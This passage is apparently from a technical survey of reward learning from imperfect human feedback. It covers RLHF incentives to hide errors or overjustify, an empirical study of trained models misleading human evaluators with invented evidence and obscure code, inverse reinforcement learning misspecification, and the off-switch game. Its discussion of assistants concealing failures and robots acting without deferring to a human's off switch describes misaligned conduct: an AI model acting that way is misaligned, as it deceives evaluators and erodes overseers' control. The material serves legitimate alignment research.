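Hiding errors looks better when this is above −4, which means when

h < 5/(5 + r).

If r = 1, the threshold is about 0.83, so an evaluator who thinks a hidden failure is twice as likely as an innocent stop would still reward hiding. The threshold falls to 0.5 at r = 5 and to 0.1 at r = 45. An evaluator who dislikes hidden failures more needs less suspicion to deter them. When Lang and colleagues trained simulated learners with different penalties and levels of suspicion, the learners switched exactly where the formula predicted.

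The table gives the true and apparent values of the three main policies in two cases, both with r = 1.

| Policy after installing the drivers | True value (p = 0.5) | Apparent value (p = 0.5, h = 0.5) | True value (p = 0.1) | Apparent value (p = 0.1, h = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Install CUDA, log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install CUDA, hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

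In the first case, the best policy is to install CUDA and log any errors, but hiding the errors looks one point better to the evaluator. This is deceptive inflation, because the evaluator overestimates the hiding policy by 1.5 points on average and judges the logging policy accurately.

In the second case, CUDA will probably fail, so the best policy is to stop after the drivers. But the evaluator is so suspicious that it takes an innocent stop for a cover-up and scores it −4.4. The trained assistant therefore attempts an installation it should have skipped and logs the likely failure to show that it hid nothing, which is called overjustification.

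### Choosing how suspicious to be

Raising h above the threshold solves the problem in the first case, but no level of suspicion solves it in the second. A hidden failure produces the same log as stopping, and a success looks much better than either, so trying CUDA with errors hidden always looks better than stopping. An evaluator with little suspicion gets hidden failures, and raising the suspicion far enough only replaces them with pointless but well-documented attempts.

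Lang and colleagues prove that J_obs equals J if the evaluator knows the exact policy and reasons perfectly about what it will do, but such an evaluator could estimate the policy's average reward without looking at any logs. In practice, accurate beliefs are hard to hold because the evaluator gives feedback before training has settled on a policy, and the policy then depends on what the evaluator believed. In the AXRP interview, host Daniel Filan points out that an evaluator who strongly suspects deception may get overjustification, while one who hardly suspects it may get deception, so neither belief turns out to be right.

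In the second case, if the assistant always stopped after the drivers, as it should, an accurate evaluator would not suspect a hidden failure, and the assistant would then gain by hiding errors. If it always hid errors, an accurate evaluator would be certain that a log with only the drivers meant a hidden failure, and the assistant would do better to log errors.

In some settings, the ordinary learner never learns to pursue the best result, however the evaluator answers the comparisons. Lang and colleagues describe a task with three possible results, two of which look identical to the evaluator. Suppose the best result is one of these two, but the action that leads to it occasionally produces the third result, which looks different, while the worse of the two can be reached every time. The learner has to give the identical pair the same score. If that score is higher than the third result's,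 the learner chooses the worse of the pair, because doing so never risks the third result. If it is lower, the learner chooses the third result.

### A study with real evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training a model makes real people worse at judging its work. In one task, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes for each question. They could consult the passage, but passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), too long to read carefully in that time. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. They could run the program on their own tests.

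Wen and colleagues trained the models on automatic substitutes for human judgement. For the questions, they used either a reward model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments or a general one trained on users' comparisons of chatbots from the website Chatbot Arena. They rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had found that people mostly write simple tests. The evaluators then judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which.

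| Training signal | Change in approval | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong answers that evaluators approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The proportion of correct answers barely changed. The last column covers only problems the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase isn't due to a different mix of problems. It also isn't due to evaluators making less effort, since they used the full three minutes on the questions in both conditions and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540).

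The trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied more on tests, and the programs often passed every test the evaluators wrote. One program that did so passed only 27 percent of the full test set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58 percent but failed the evaluator's first test.

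Wen and colleagues present this as a result of standard training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) examined the code and dispute that in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. Both reward models for the question-answering task received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the passage. The language model received only a short piece of the passage, and by GPT-4o's assessment, 86 to 88 percent of these pieces didn't contain enough information to determine the answer. The language model could therefore rarely learn to answer correctly, and the reward models lacked the information needed to check its answers.

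Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model. Using roughly the original setup, they again found that the learned reward rose while accuracy didn't. They then switched to a newer language model that could handle long texts, let it reason before answering, and gave both models the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent. When they shortened the passages again and withheld them from the reward model, but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result may therefore also have depended on the older model.

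Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the study with human evaluators or retrain the programming model. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short, and a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. Nobody has shown how much this contributed. According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers defended the missing information as a realistic feature of human evaluation, although their paper doesn't mention it.

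The human measurements remain valid for the models that Wen and colleagues trained, and they show that a model can learn from an automatic signal to mislead people who took no part in its training. They are much weaker evidence about training in which the judge has enough information. In one respect the critique makes the study a better illustration of the theory, since a judge who can't see the passage can reward only how an argument sounds. But Lang and colleagues assume that the learner sees everything, and the learner in this study usually couldn't see the answer either. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and question only how far standard training with paid annotators makes models misleading.

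### Interpreting feedback through the evaluator's belief

In the installation example, the learner fails because it uses a misspecified feedback model that ignores B. A learner that knew B could look for a reward that explains the evaluator's choices given what the evaluator believed. If the people watching the robot hand approved because they thought it had grasped the ball, the learner could conclude that grasping is good without also concluding that hovering is good.

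Even then, several rewards may fit the choices equally well. Lang and colleagues prove that the choices determine G up to a constant and a set of changes they call the ambiguity, ker B ∩ im Γ. Here ker B contains every change to the values of histories that cancels out in the evaluator's estimate for every observation, and im Γ contains every change the learner could produce by assigning a reward to each state and adding up the rewards along a history. A change in both sets can therefore come from rewards on states without affecting the feedback.

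The CUDA example has this problem. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant had arranged to discard errors. Suppose the evaluator considers the two cases equally likely. Adding 10 to the reward for a success with errors hidden and subtracting 10 from the reward for an ordinary success then leaves the evaluator's estimate for that log unchanged. The learner might therefore assign a reward of 20 to a success with errors hidden and 0 to an ordinary success, and no comparison would rule this out. With p = 0.5 and r = 1, its estimated values would then be 8 for hiding errors and −1.5 for logging them.

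A second example has no such ambiguity. The assistant installs Python, for a reward of 1, and can then try to install NumPy, a library for numerical work. Success adds 5 to the reward and failure subtracts 1. By default the installer logs only errors, so the evaluator can't tell a successful NumPy installation from stopping after Python. A verbose option would reveal the success, but the evaluator dislikes the long log, which subtracts r from the reward.

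Here the learner can work out the value of stopping from other logs. It knows the value of a failed installation after Python, and it can learn how much a failure changes the value from a log where the assistant skipped Python. Subtracting that change gives the value of stopping. Suppose stopping is worth 1, the evaluator values the ambiguous log at 5.5, and the learner knows that the evaluator assigns probability 0.9 to a quiet success. Then a quiet success must be worth (5.5 − 0.1 × 1)/0.9 = 6. This assumes that the value of a history is the sum of the rewards for its states.

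Lang and colleagues compared an ordinary learner with one that knew B, using the exact choice probabilities of a simulated evaluator. The penalty r was 1 throughout.

| Task | Chance of success | What the evaluator believes when the log is silent | Ordinary learner | Learner that knows B | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 0.5 | Hidden failure, 0.5 | Hides errors | Hides errors | Logs errors |
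| CUDA | 0.1 | Hidden failure, 0.9 | Installs, logs errors | Stops | Stops |
| NumPy | 0.5 | Quiet success, 0.9 | Stops | Installs quietly | Installs quietly |
| NumPy | 0.5 | Quiet success, 0.1 | Installs with verbose log | Installs quietly | Installs quietly |

The learner that knew B found the best policy in three of the four cases, and the ordinary learner found it in none. Lang and colleagues attribute the success in the second row to luck, because the ambiguity in the CUDA task allowed other answers. So only the two NumPy rows show the method working for the reason the theory gives. In another example, some rewards that fit the feedback lead to a worse policy than ignoring B does, so knowing the evaluator's belief doesn't always help.

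The third row also shows how broad the definition of overjustification is. The ordinary learner skips installing NumPy because an optimistic evaluator assumes NumPy was installed. This is clearly deceptive inflation, but the paper's table also classifies it as overjustification. Under the best policy, the evaluator underestimates quiet successes by 0.25 on average (E⁻). An assistant that never installs NumPy has no successes to underestimate, so E⁻ falls to zero even though the assistant justifies nothing.

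### Errors in the assumed belief

Nobody knows a real evaluator's belief matrix B exactly. Lang and colleagues prove that if there is no ambiguity and the assumed matrix differs from B by a small enough amount ρ, the error in the inferred G is at most ρ times the size of G times a constant. This constant grows as B comes closer to leaving an ambiguity.

The NumPy example shows why the constant matters. Suppose the evaluator gives a quiet success a probability of 0.9 but the learner assumes 0.8. The learner then infers that a quiet success is worth (5.5 − 0.2)/0.8 ≈ 6.6 instead of 6. If the evaluator's probability is 0.1 and the learner assumes 0.2, the evaluator's estimate is 1.5 and the learner infers (1.5 − 0.8)/0.2 = 3.5. Both assumptions are off by 0.1, but the second causes four times the error because the evaluator's estimate depends little on the value of an event they consider unlikely.

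*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) studies a related problem in which the learner, rather than the evaluator, sees only part of the situation. It bounds the error in the learned reward. One part of the bound shrinks as people make more comparisons, but another comes from the learner's imperfect model of its environment, and more comparisons don't remove it.

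### Doing without an exact belief model

Even an approximate B would be hard to write down for a real task, because it requires a probability for every possible history given every observation, and people don't think that way. Lang and Forré suppose instead that people judge work by a limited number of features, such as whether code is valid or has a security flaw. A belief is a list of how strongly each feature seems to be present, and the value of a history is a weighted sum of its actual features.

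In one example, the features are security flaws, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. An evaluator rates four pieces of code. Only one has a security flaw, and the evaluator misses it. Since the evaluator never knowingly rates code with a security flaw, their feedback is compatible with any opinion about such flaws, including that they are good.

The ambiguity disappears if the evaluator also scores one piece of code with a flaw they notice, even though they still miss the other one. Suppose they give 3 to valid code whose flaw they miss and −7 to valid code whose flaw they notice. The flaw is then worth −10, so the first piece of code also deserves −7. If the learner knows which flaw the evaluator missed, it can use the evaluator's own values to correct the mistake.

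Lang and Forré introduce covering models to avoid having to specify the evaluator's features exactly. A model covers the true one if it can reproduce every combination of real values and feedback that the true one allows. They prove that a covering model with no ambiguity leads to the correct values, even if its features differ from the evaluator's. But a covering model always leaves at least as much ambiguity as the true one, so although a very flexible model is more likely to cover the true one, it is less likely to single out one answer.

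Extra knowledge about the evaluator can reduce this ambiguity. In another example, the evaluator watches a hand press a button from below and can't tell how high the hand or the button is. The feedback is ambiguous if the learner allows for the possibility that the evaluator values the same arrangement differently when it is upside down, but not if the learner knows that orientation doesn't matter to the evaluator.

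For practical use, Lang and Forré suggest taking the features from the internal activations of a large AI model. One version of the model would process what really happened, and another would process what the evaluator saw. This replaces the exact belief matrix with three other assumptions:

- A fixed linear formula can translate the model's activations into the evaluator's features. Lang and Forré cite interpretability research that has found many human concepts represented in roughly this way.
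- The same formula, applied to the second version, gives what the evaluator believes, including their mistakes.
- The observations are varied enough that their activations can be combined to reproduce those of any real history.

Lang and Forré haven't tested their proposal in experiments, and they call the second assumption its most speculative part. They suggest prompting the second version to think like a typical human evaluator, but a prompt may change a model's answers without changing its activations. They cite evidence that activations can reveal whether a statement is true even when the model's output is false. If the second version's activations still represented a security flaw that the evaluator had missed, the learner would infer that the evaluator had seen the flaw and approved of it.

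## Demonstrators who act almost optimally

A learner can use demonstrations of a task instead of people's judgments of its work. Inverse reinforcement learning takes a record of someone's behaviour and infers the reward that person seems to be pursuing. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) points out that a robot car that only copies an expert driver can fail at intersections the expert never visited. A system that infers what the driver was trying to achieve can plan a way through those intersections.

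The inference needs a behavioural model, which is a feedback model where the feedback is a person's actions. Most work uses one of three behavioural models. Two of them, optimality and the Boltzmann model, rely on Q(s, a), the total reward a person would collect by taking action a in situation s and acting perfectly from then on.

- **Optimality:** the person always takes an action with the highest Q.
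- **Boltzmann:** the person follows the Boltzmann choice rule, with Q as the value of each action.
- **Maximum causal entropy:** the person maximises reward plus a bonus, with weight α, for keeping their actions random.

All three also need the dynamics (where each action leads, and with what probability) and a discount rate γ. A reward that arrives after k steps counts for γ^k of its value, so a low γ describes someone short-sighted.

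*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) argues that no model of how preferences produce behaviour will ever be exactly right outside very narrow settings, because a full account would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science. For example, most models use a constant discount rate, but a large body of research suggests that people discount hyperbolically, steeply over the near future and more gently after that.

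### A short-sighted walk to lunch

Suppose an office worker can get lunch from a vending machine one minute away, worth 1, or a canteen five minutes away, worth 3. At γ = 0.9 per minute, the machine is worth 0.9 and the canteen 0.9⁵ × 3 = 1.77, so the canteen is the better choice. But this worker is short-sighted and discounts at γ = 0.5, which makes the machine worth 0.50 and the canteen 0.09. At β = 5, the worker goes to the machine on 88 percent of days.

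A learner watching the worker has the correct β and walking times but assumes γ = 0.9. To produce the same 88 percent, the canteen's value R must satisfy 0.9 − 0.59R = 0.50 − 0.09, so the learner infers that R = 0.84. It concludes that the worker likes the canteen less than the machine, and another year of observations would only make it more confident. A robot that used this estimate to fetch lunch from a spot equally far from both would go to the machine.

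The table repeats the calculation for workers who are less short-sighted. The robot in the last column starts where the worker does and plans with γ = 0.9, so it goes to the canteen only if its estimate of the canteen's value is above 1.52.

| Worker's γ | Inferred value of the canteen | Where the robot goes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 3.00 | Canteen |
| 0.88 | 2.72 | Canteen |
| 0.80 | 1.83 | Canteen |
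| 0.70 | 1.19 | Machine |
| 0.50 | 0.84 | Machine |

The learner's model fits the observed behaviour perfectly in every row. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) makes the general point that when people don't follow the assumed decision model, the inferred reward is still well defined but may differ from their own.

### Which errors a model can survive

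Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out exactly which errors in the assumed behavioural model are harmless. Let f be the model the learner assumes and g the one the person follows, where each turns a reward function into a policy. With unlimited data, the learner sees the policy g(R*), where R* is the true reward, and picks some reward R′ for which f(R′) = g(R*). The model f is robust to g if every such R′ is equivalent to R*, whatever R* is. The definition also requires that R′ be equivalent to R* when the person does follow f, and that f be able to produce every policy g can produce.

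"Equivalent" can mean that R′ and R* have the same best policies, or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order. The stricter standard matters when a robot can't find the best policy and has to choose among worse ones.

| Assumed model | Errors that leave the best policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | None | None |
| Boltzmann | Any, if the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | A wrong β |
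| Maximum causal entropy | A wrong α, and others with no simple description | A wrong α |

The optimality model assumes that the person takes all of the best actions and no others. If the person takes one wrong turn, the learner infers that they wanted to go that way. If two routes are equally good and the person only ever uses one, the learner infers that the other is worse. Even perfect behaviour doesn't reveal the whole ranking of policies, because two reward functions can share a best policy and rank the others differently.

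The Boltzmann model tolerates more because the learner takes the most frequent action to be the best one. Suppose three cafés are worth 3, 2 and 1, and a person goes to the best one 60 percent of the time and splits the other days evenly between the other two. The learner still identifies the best café, even though a person who fit the Boltzmann model would visit the second-best café more often than the worst. But it wrongly concludes that those two are equally good, which is why the stricter standard allows only an error in β. The short-sighted worker fails even the looser standard, because the action they take most often isn't the best one.

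A wrong β is harmless because it only rescales the reward, as in the first section. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also bounds how much value a person loses because their β differs from the one assumed. The bound grows with the square of the relative error.

Maximum causal entropy falls between the other two. Its bonus for randomness covers later choices as well as the current one, so a person who follows it may favour an action that leads to many similar options over the action with the highest reward. The most frequent action is therefore not a reliable sign of the best one.

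### Slight errors about time and chance

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount rate or wrong dynamics, however small the error.

To see why this holds for the discount rate, suppose we add a loan to the true reward, so that the person gains 900 points for taking a detour and loses 1,000 one step later. Someone with γ = 0.9 is indifferent to the loan, because 0.9 × 1,000 = 900, so they behave the same with or without it. To a robot that assumes γ = 0.89 and plans with it, the loan is worth 900 − 890 = 10 points, which could outweigh everything else in the task. The robot sees the same behaviour in both cases, so whatever reward it infers is wrong in at least one of them. If the discount rates were closer, a bigger loan would have the same effect.

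The argument about dynamics instead relies on rewards for accidental moves. In their later paper, Skalse and Abate use the example of a slippery grid, where a person who tries to step right is equally likely to go straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. Suppose one reward function gives 1 point for each of these moves, and another gives −1 for going straight right and 2 for either diagonal. Both average 1 point per attempt. If leftward moves earn the opposite amounts, a person behaves identically under both. On a floor that isn't slippery, the first reward function favours going right and the second favours going left. A learner that wrongly assumes the floor isn't slippery therefore can't tell which way it should go.

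If people slipped only 1 percent of the time, the diagonals would have to be worth 199 points each for this trick to work. Small errors are therefore dangerous mainly when the true reward might contain huge loans or depend enormously on rare accidents.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that a nearly correct discount rate does not guarantee a nearly correct ranking of policies, although Skalse and Abate had expected in 2023 that it would. The paper measures the distance between two rewards on a scale where 0 means they rank policies the same way, 1 means they rank them in the opposite order, and about 0.5 means they are unrelated. With any error in the discount rate or the dynamics, none of the three models can guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred reward and the true one.

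Slight changes in the person's behaviour can be even worse. At β = 1, someone who prefers one of two options by 0.02 picks it 50.5 percent of the time. If the preference is reversed, they pick it 49.5 percent of the time, so a shift of one percentage point reverses the inferred reward. Ruling out small rewards doesn't solve this, because a reward can be large and still consist almost entirely of amounts that are given at one step and taken back later.

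### Why better models can still help

Hong and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion, even though they prove that a tiny error in the model can ruin the inference. In their example of such an error, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and a hidden parameter θ determines whether low or high numbers earn more reward. The learner sees one choice, the number 1, and concludes that θ is close to 1. But the true θ is below 0.001, and for such values this person greatly overrates numbers in a tiny interval around 1. The interval is so narrow that the person's overall behaviour hardly differs from the assumed model, yet the one observed choice falls inside it. The estimate is therefore almost as wrong as possible.

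A real person's quirks are unlikely to sit exactly where the data happen to fall. When behaviour meets the smoothness condition from the first section, the divergence between the person and the model limits the expected error in the reward. For a person with discount rate γ* and a learner that assumes γ′, Hong and colleagues prove that this divergence is at most

2 · A · R_max · |γ′ − γ*| / ((1 − γ′)(1 − γ*)),

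where A is the number of actions and R_max the largest reward. The error in the reward therefore shrinks to zero as the assumed discount rate approaches the real one. As a number, though, the bound can be useless. With five actions, a largest reward of 3, and discount rates of 0.98 and 0.97, it comes to 500. These figures resemble Hong and colleagues' own grid experiments, where the learner's estimate could never be off by more than 3.

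The experiments are better evidence that the approach works. In three small grids, a simulated person could stop at a nearby waypoint worth 1 or cross dangerous ground to a goal worth 3. The learner had to infer the goal's value. The researchers made the person increasingly short-sighted or increasingly overconfident about not slipping. In both cases, the error in the inferred value was small when the person differed slightly from the model, and it rose gradually as the difference grew.

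They then recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate these players and had a learner infer the pad's position from the policy's behaviour. At first the learner assumed near-perfect play. Its estimate steadily improved as they mixed more of the trained policy into its model of the player. This is encouraging, but the mixing moved the model directly towards the policy that had generated the data, and researchers who improve a model by guesswork may not approach the right one so directly.

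These results don't contradict those of Skalse and Abate, who ask whether a guarantee holds for every possible reward and acknowledge that a single bad pair of rewards is enough to break it. Hong and colleagues instead assume that only one reward fits the behaviour, and they bound the average error. Their smoothness condition also excludes hidden loans, since changing the size of a loan would not change what the person does. In most of their experiments, as in the lunch example, the learner infers only one number, so there can be no hidden loan.

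They also measure error differently. Hong and colleagues use the squared distance between reward parameters. Skalse and Abate object that two very small rewards can be close by this measure yet rank all policies in opposite orders, while doubling a reward moves it far away without changing any decision. Skalse and Abate also point out that in most real problems many rewards fit the behaviour equally well.

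If the learner considers a small, simple set of rewards, a slightly wrong behavioural model will probably do only slight harm. But this holds only if the true reward is in the set.

### When a bias is informative

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that irrational people are often easier to learn from than perfectly rational ones, if the learner knows their bias. In one of their grids, a rational person always walks around a hole to reach a reward of 4, whether a nearer reward is worth 1 or nothing. A person who looks only five steps ahead goes to the nearer reward if it is worth 1 and ignores it if it is worth nothing. The short-sighted person collects less, but their behaviour reveals the value of both rewards.

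Chan and colleagues simulated eight kinds of irrationality, including random noise, optimism, short-sightedness and overconfidence about controlling chance. In small random environments, seven of the eight helped at some settings: a learner with a correct model of the irrationality inferred the reward better than it could from a rational demonstrator. The exception was a distorted sense of how large gains and losses are.

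They saw the same effect in a simulation of a driver merging into traffic, with four possible rewards. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, they behaved similarly under all four. The learner typically gave the correct reward a probability of 25 percent, no better than guessing. When the driver planned only three steps ahead, the probability rose to 50 percent, because a driver who cared a lot about speed would go off the road to overtake.

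When the learner treated biased people as Boltzmann-rational, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored their behaviour entirely. In many cases, however, the learner only needed to assume the right kind of bias. Assuming the wrong degree of short-sightedness, or even the wrong form of it, still worked better than assuming Boltzmann noise. These people were all simulated and each had exactly one bias, so the results show how much a learner can gain from knowing a bias, but not how easily anyone could identify one in practice.

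### People who are trying to teach

People sometimes act differently when they know a robot is learning from them. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, compare a literal demonstrator, who does the task well, with a pedagogic one, who chooses the actions that will teach the robot the most. The robot can also interpret a demonstration as either literal or pedagogic.

In their example, a robot must infer from a person's behavior whether it may walk on the grass. Pavement is always allowed. If grass is allowed too, a literal person walks on each equally often, while a pedagogic person always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. The robot starts out treating both possibilities as equally likely, then sees the person take the pavement. If it assumes the person is literal, it lowers the probability that grass is allowed from 1/2 to 1/3, whereas if it assumes the person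 is pedagogic, it lowers the probability to zero.

If the robot wrongly assumes that a pedagogic person is literal, it stays more doubtful than it needs to be. If it wrongly assumes that a literal person is pedagogic, it can become certain of something false. Milli and Dragan prove that reading the person literally is the safer mistake in any task where the person and the robot share the same goal. Let U(person, robot) be how well a pair does. Then

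U(pedagogic, pedagogic) ≥ U(pedagogic, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, pedagogic).

1. The pedagogic robot is by definition the best partner for a pedagogic person, which gives the first inequality.
2. A pedagogic person adapts to a literal robot and does at least as well with it as a literal person would, which gives the second.
3. The literal robot is the best partner for a literal person, which gives the third.

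The two mismatched pairs are second and last in this ranking.

They then tested the robots on demonstrations by 60 people in a grid with three colours of tile, where each colour was either safe or dangerous. Some participants earned points only for their own moves, while others also earned points for how well a learner did after watching them. As the theorem predicts, the literal robot did significantly better with people who were teaching than the pedagogic robot did with people who weren't. But even with people who were teaching, the pedagogic robot did no better than the literal one, and slightly worse on average.

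Part of the reason is that the pedagogic model was the better description of only 70 percent of the participants who were asked to teach. But in simulations, this mix of people lowered the pedagogic robot's accuracy only to about 90 percent, which would still have been higher than the literal robot's. People must also have departed from the model in ways that Milli and Dragan didn't identify.

A more accurate model of the demonstrator doesn't necessarily fix this. Milli and Dragan construct a set of nine observations where one model gives the observed actions four times the likelihood that another does, but is worse at recovering the rewards behind them. The first model is better at predicting an action that identifies the reward under either model, so its extra accuracy adds nothing to the inference. The other model is better at predicting the ambiguous action, where accuracy helps to identify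 the reward.

Chan and colleagues' advice to model people's biases is compatible with this, because their simulated people had the assumed bias, while Milli and Dragan's participants followed the pedagogic model only loosely. A detailed model is useful when it is roughly right about the people in question, but when it isn't, a cruder model that draws weaker conclusions can be safer.

### Checking how rational the person looks

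A robot can get some warning that its model is wrong by checking how well its best hypothesis explains what the person did. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) does this by estimating β, which designers normally fix in advance. The estimate is high if the person seems close to optimal under at least one hypothesis, and low if they seem to act at random under all of them. A low estimate suggests that the person wants something the robot's hypotheses don't include.

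Suppose a robot arm carries cups for a person who may want the cup kept near the table or kept away from the laptop. The person can guide the arm along one of four paths. To someone who cares about the table, path 1 is worth 1, path 3 is worth 0.5, and the others are worth nothing. To someone who cares about the laptop, path 2 is worth 1 and the others are worth nothing. One robot assumes β = 4. Another initially assigns equal probability to β = 4 and β = 0, where β = 0 means that neither wish explains the choice. Both robots start with equal probabilities for the two wishes. The table shows the probabilities they assign after seeing the same path three times.

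| Path shown | β fixed at 4: probability of "table" | β unknown: probability of "table" | β unknown: probability that β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path 1 | Over 99.9% | 98% | 5% |
| Path 3 | 99.7% | 52% | 95% |

A person who keeps choosing path 3 probably wants something else, such as keeping the cup away from their own body. The robot with a fixed β still becomes almost certain that the wish about the table is right, because path 3 fits it slightly better than the other wish. When β is unknown, the robot learns almost nothing about the two wishes and becomes fairly sure that neither is right. This happens because, when β = 0, every action is equally likely under every hypothesis, so the person's behaviour gives no reason to change the starting probabilities. The designers must also fix the overall scale of the rewards, or the robot could explain a low β as a weak preference.

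Bobu and colleagues found the same pattern with a robot arm whose hypotheses about what a person wanted covered efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. After a perfect simulated demonstration of staying near the table, the robot correctly inferred this preference with the highest available β. After a real person's less steady demonstration, it inferred the same preference with a lower β. When the simulated demonstrator kept a cup away from a person's body, which none of the hypotheses covered, the robot's belief spread over all of them at the lowest values of β. The robot could then stop and ask for clarification, or ignore the input and carry on with its original task.

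A low β might mean that the person is clumsy, or that the learner is missing something the person could see. In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) point out that a doctor's decisions can look poor when the records leave out information the doctor had at the time. They look for the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the decisions appear optimal.

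β can be high even when the person wants something outside the robot's hypotheses. Bobu and colleagues warn that those hypotheses may still explain the person's input fairly well, and the robot will then mistake the remaining mismatch for slight noise. For instance, if the laptop sits right in front of the person, a path that avoids the person also avoids the laptop. Adding hypotheses makes the problem worse, because one of them is more likely to fit by accident.

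The short-sighted office worker would pass the check easily. With β = 5 and a canteen worth 0.84, the learner predicts the worker's choices exactly. Suppose the learner also sees days when the worker starts one minute from the machine and two minutes from the canteen, and chooses the canteen 78 percent of the time. If it can adjust both β and the canteen's value, it can still fit both sets of days exactly, with β = 12 and a canteen worth 1.24. The higher β makes the worker look more rational, but the robot would still go to the machine when it should go to the canteen. The mismatch appears only with a third starting point, three minutes from the canteen, where the worker chooses the machine 65 percent of the time and the learner predicts 49 percent. Bobu and colleagues likewise conclude that a robot needs much more input, and more varied input, to rule out every wrong explanation.

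## An off switch that depends on trusting the person

A command to stop is also feedback. When a person reaches for a robot's off switch, the robot can treat this as evidence that its plan is bad. That evidence is weaker if the robot assumes people often press the switch by mistake. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) used this idea in *The Off-Switch Game* to work out when a robot would leave its off switch working.

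In their game, the robot is considering an action but doesn't know its value to the person, U. The robot's only aim is to do what is best for the person, and it has three choices:

- act at once and bypass the person, which is worth U
- switch itself off, which is worth 0
- propose the action and wait, so that the person either allows it (worth U) or switches the robot off (worth 0)

Waiting is useful only because the person's decision depends on U. If the person decided at random, waiting would never be better than following the robot's own best guess.

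### Why deferring is never worse

A rational person allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so waiting is worth U in the first case and 0 in the second. For every possible value of U, this is at least as good as acting and at least as good as switching off, so it is also at least as good on average. The gain over the robot's next best choice is

Δ = min{ P(U > 0) · E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) · E[−U | U < 0] }.

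The first term is the benefit the robot would lose by switching itself off, and the second is the harm it would risk by acting at once. If the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, both terms are positive and waiting is strictly best.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −5 with probability 0.1. Acting at once is worth 9 − 0.5 = 8.5 on average. Deferring to a faultless person is worth 9.0 on average, because the person blocks the harmful case. The robot therefore defers even though it is 90 percent sure the action is good.

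### Believing that people make mistakes

Now suppose the robot believes that the person errs 10 percent of the time, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.1 × 5 = 8.05. This is less than the 8.5 the robot expects from acting without asking, so it doesn't defer. If the person really errs only 1 percent of the time, deferring is worth about 8.9, and the robot's wrong feedback model loses it 0.4 points. Because the robot never asks, it also never sees the answers that would reveal the person's real error rate.

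With an error rate of ε, deferring is worth 9 − 9.5ε, so the robot stops deferring once it believes ε is above about 5.3 percent. Nearly all of the loss comes from the person blocking good actions. Under the Boltzmann rule, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use, a person who allows the harmful action 10 percent of the time blocks the good one only 1.2 percent of the time. Deferring is then worth 8.84, so the robot defers.

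They also derive a formula for a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance v. If π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U, and π′ is its slope, the gain from deferring is

Δ = v · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(the person overrules the robot's best guess).

The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the person's decisions follow U. The second term is what the robot would lose if the person overruled it at random. For example, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool has little uncertainty about what it should do, and the toddler's button presses reveal little about U, so the car should ignore them. But under the same formula, an overconfident robot can ignore a competent adult.

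Making the robot extremely uncertain isn't a good solution, because an extremely uncertain robot does less useful work. In the researchers' simulations, the robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any belief about U and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

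Even a very low error rate can stop a robot from asking. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives the example of an assistant considering whether to book a hotel that could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to its user, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average and asking a faultless user is worth 40.5, so the assistant books without asking if it thinks the answer would mislead it more than about 1.2 percent of the time. The threshold falls as the robot becomes more confident. In the earlier example, reducing the probability of harm from 10 to 1 percent lowers the threshold from 5.3 to 0.5 percent.

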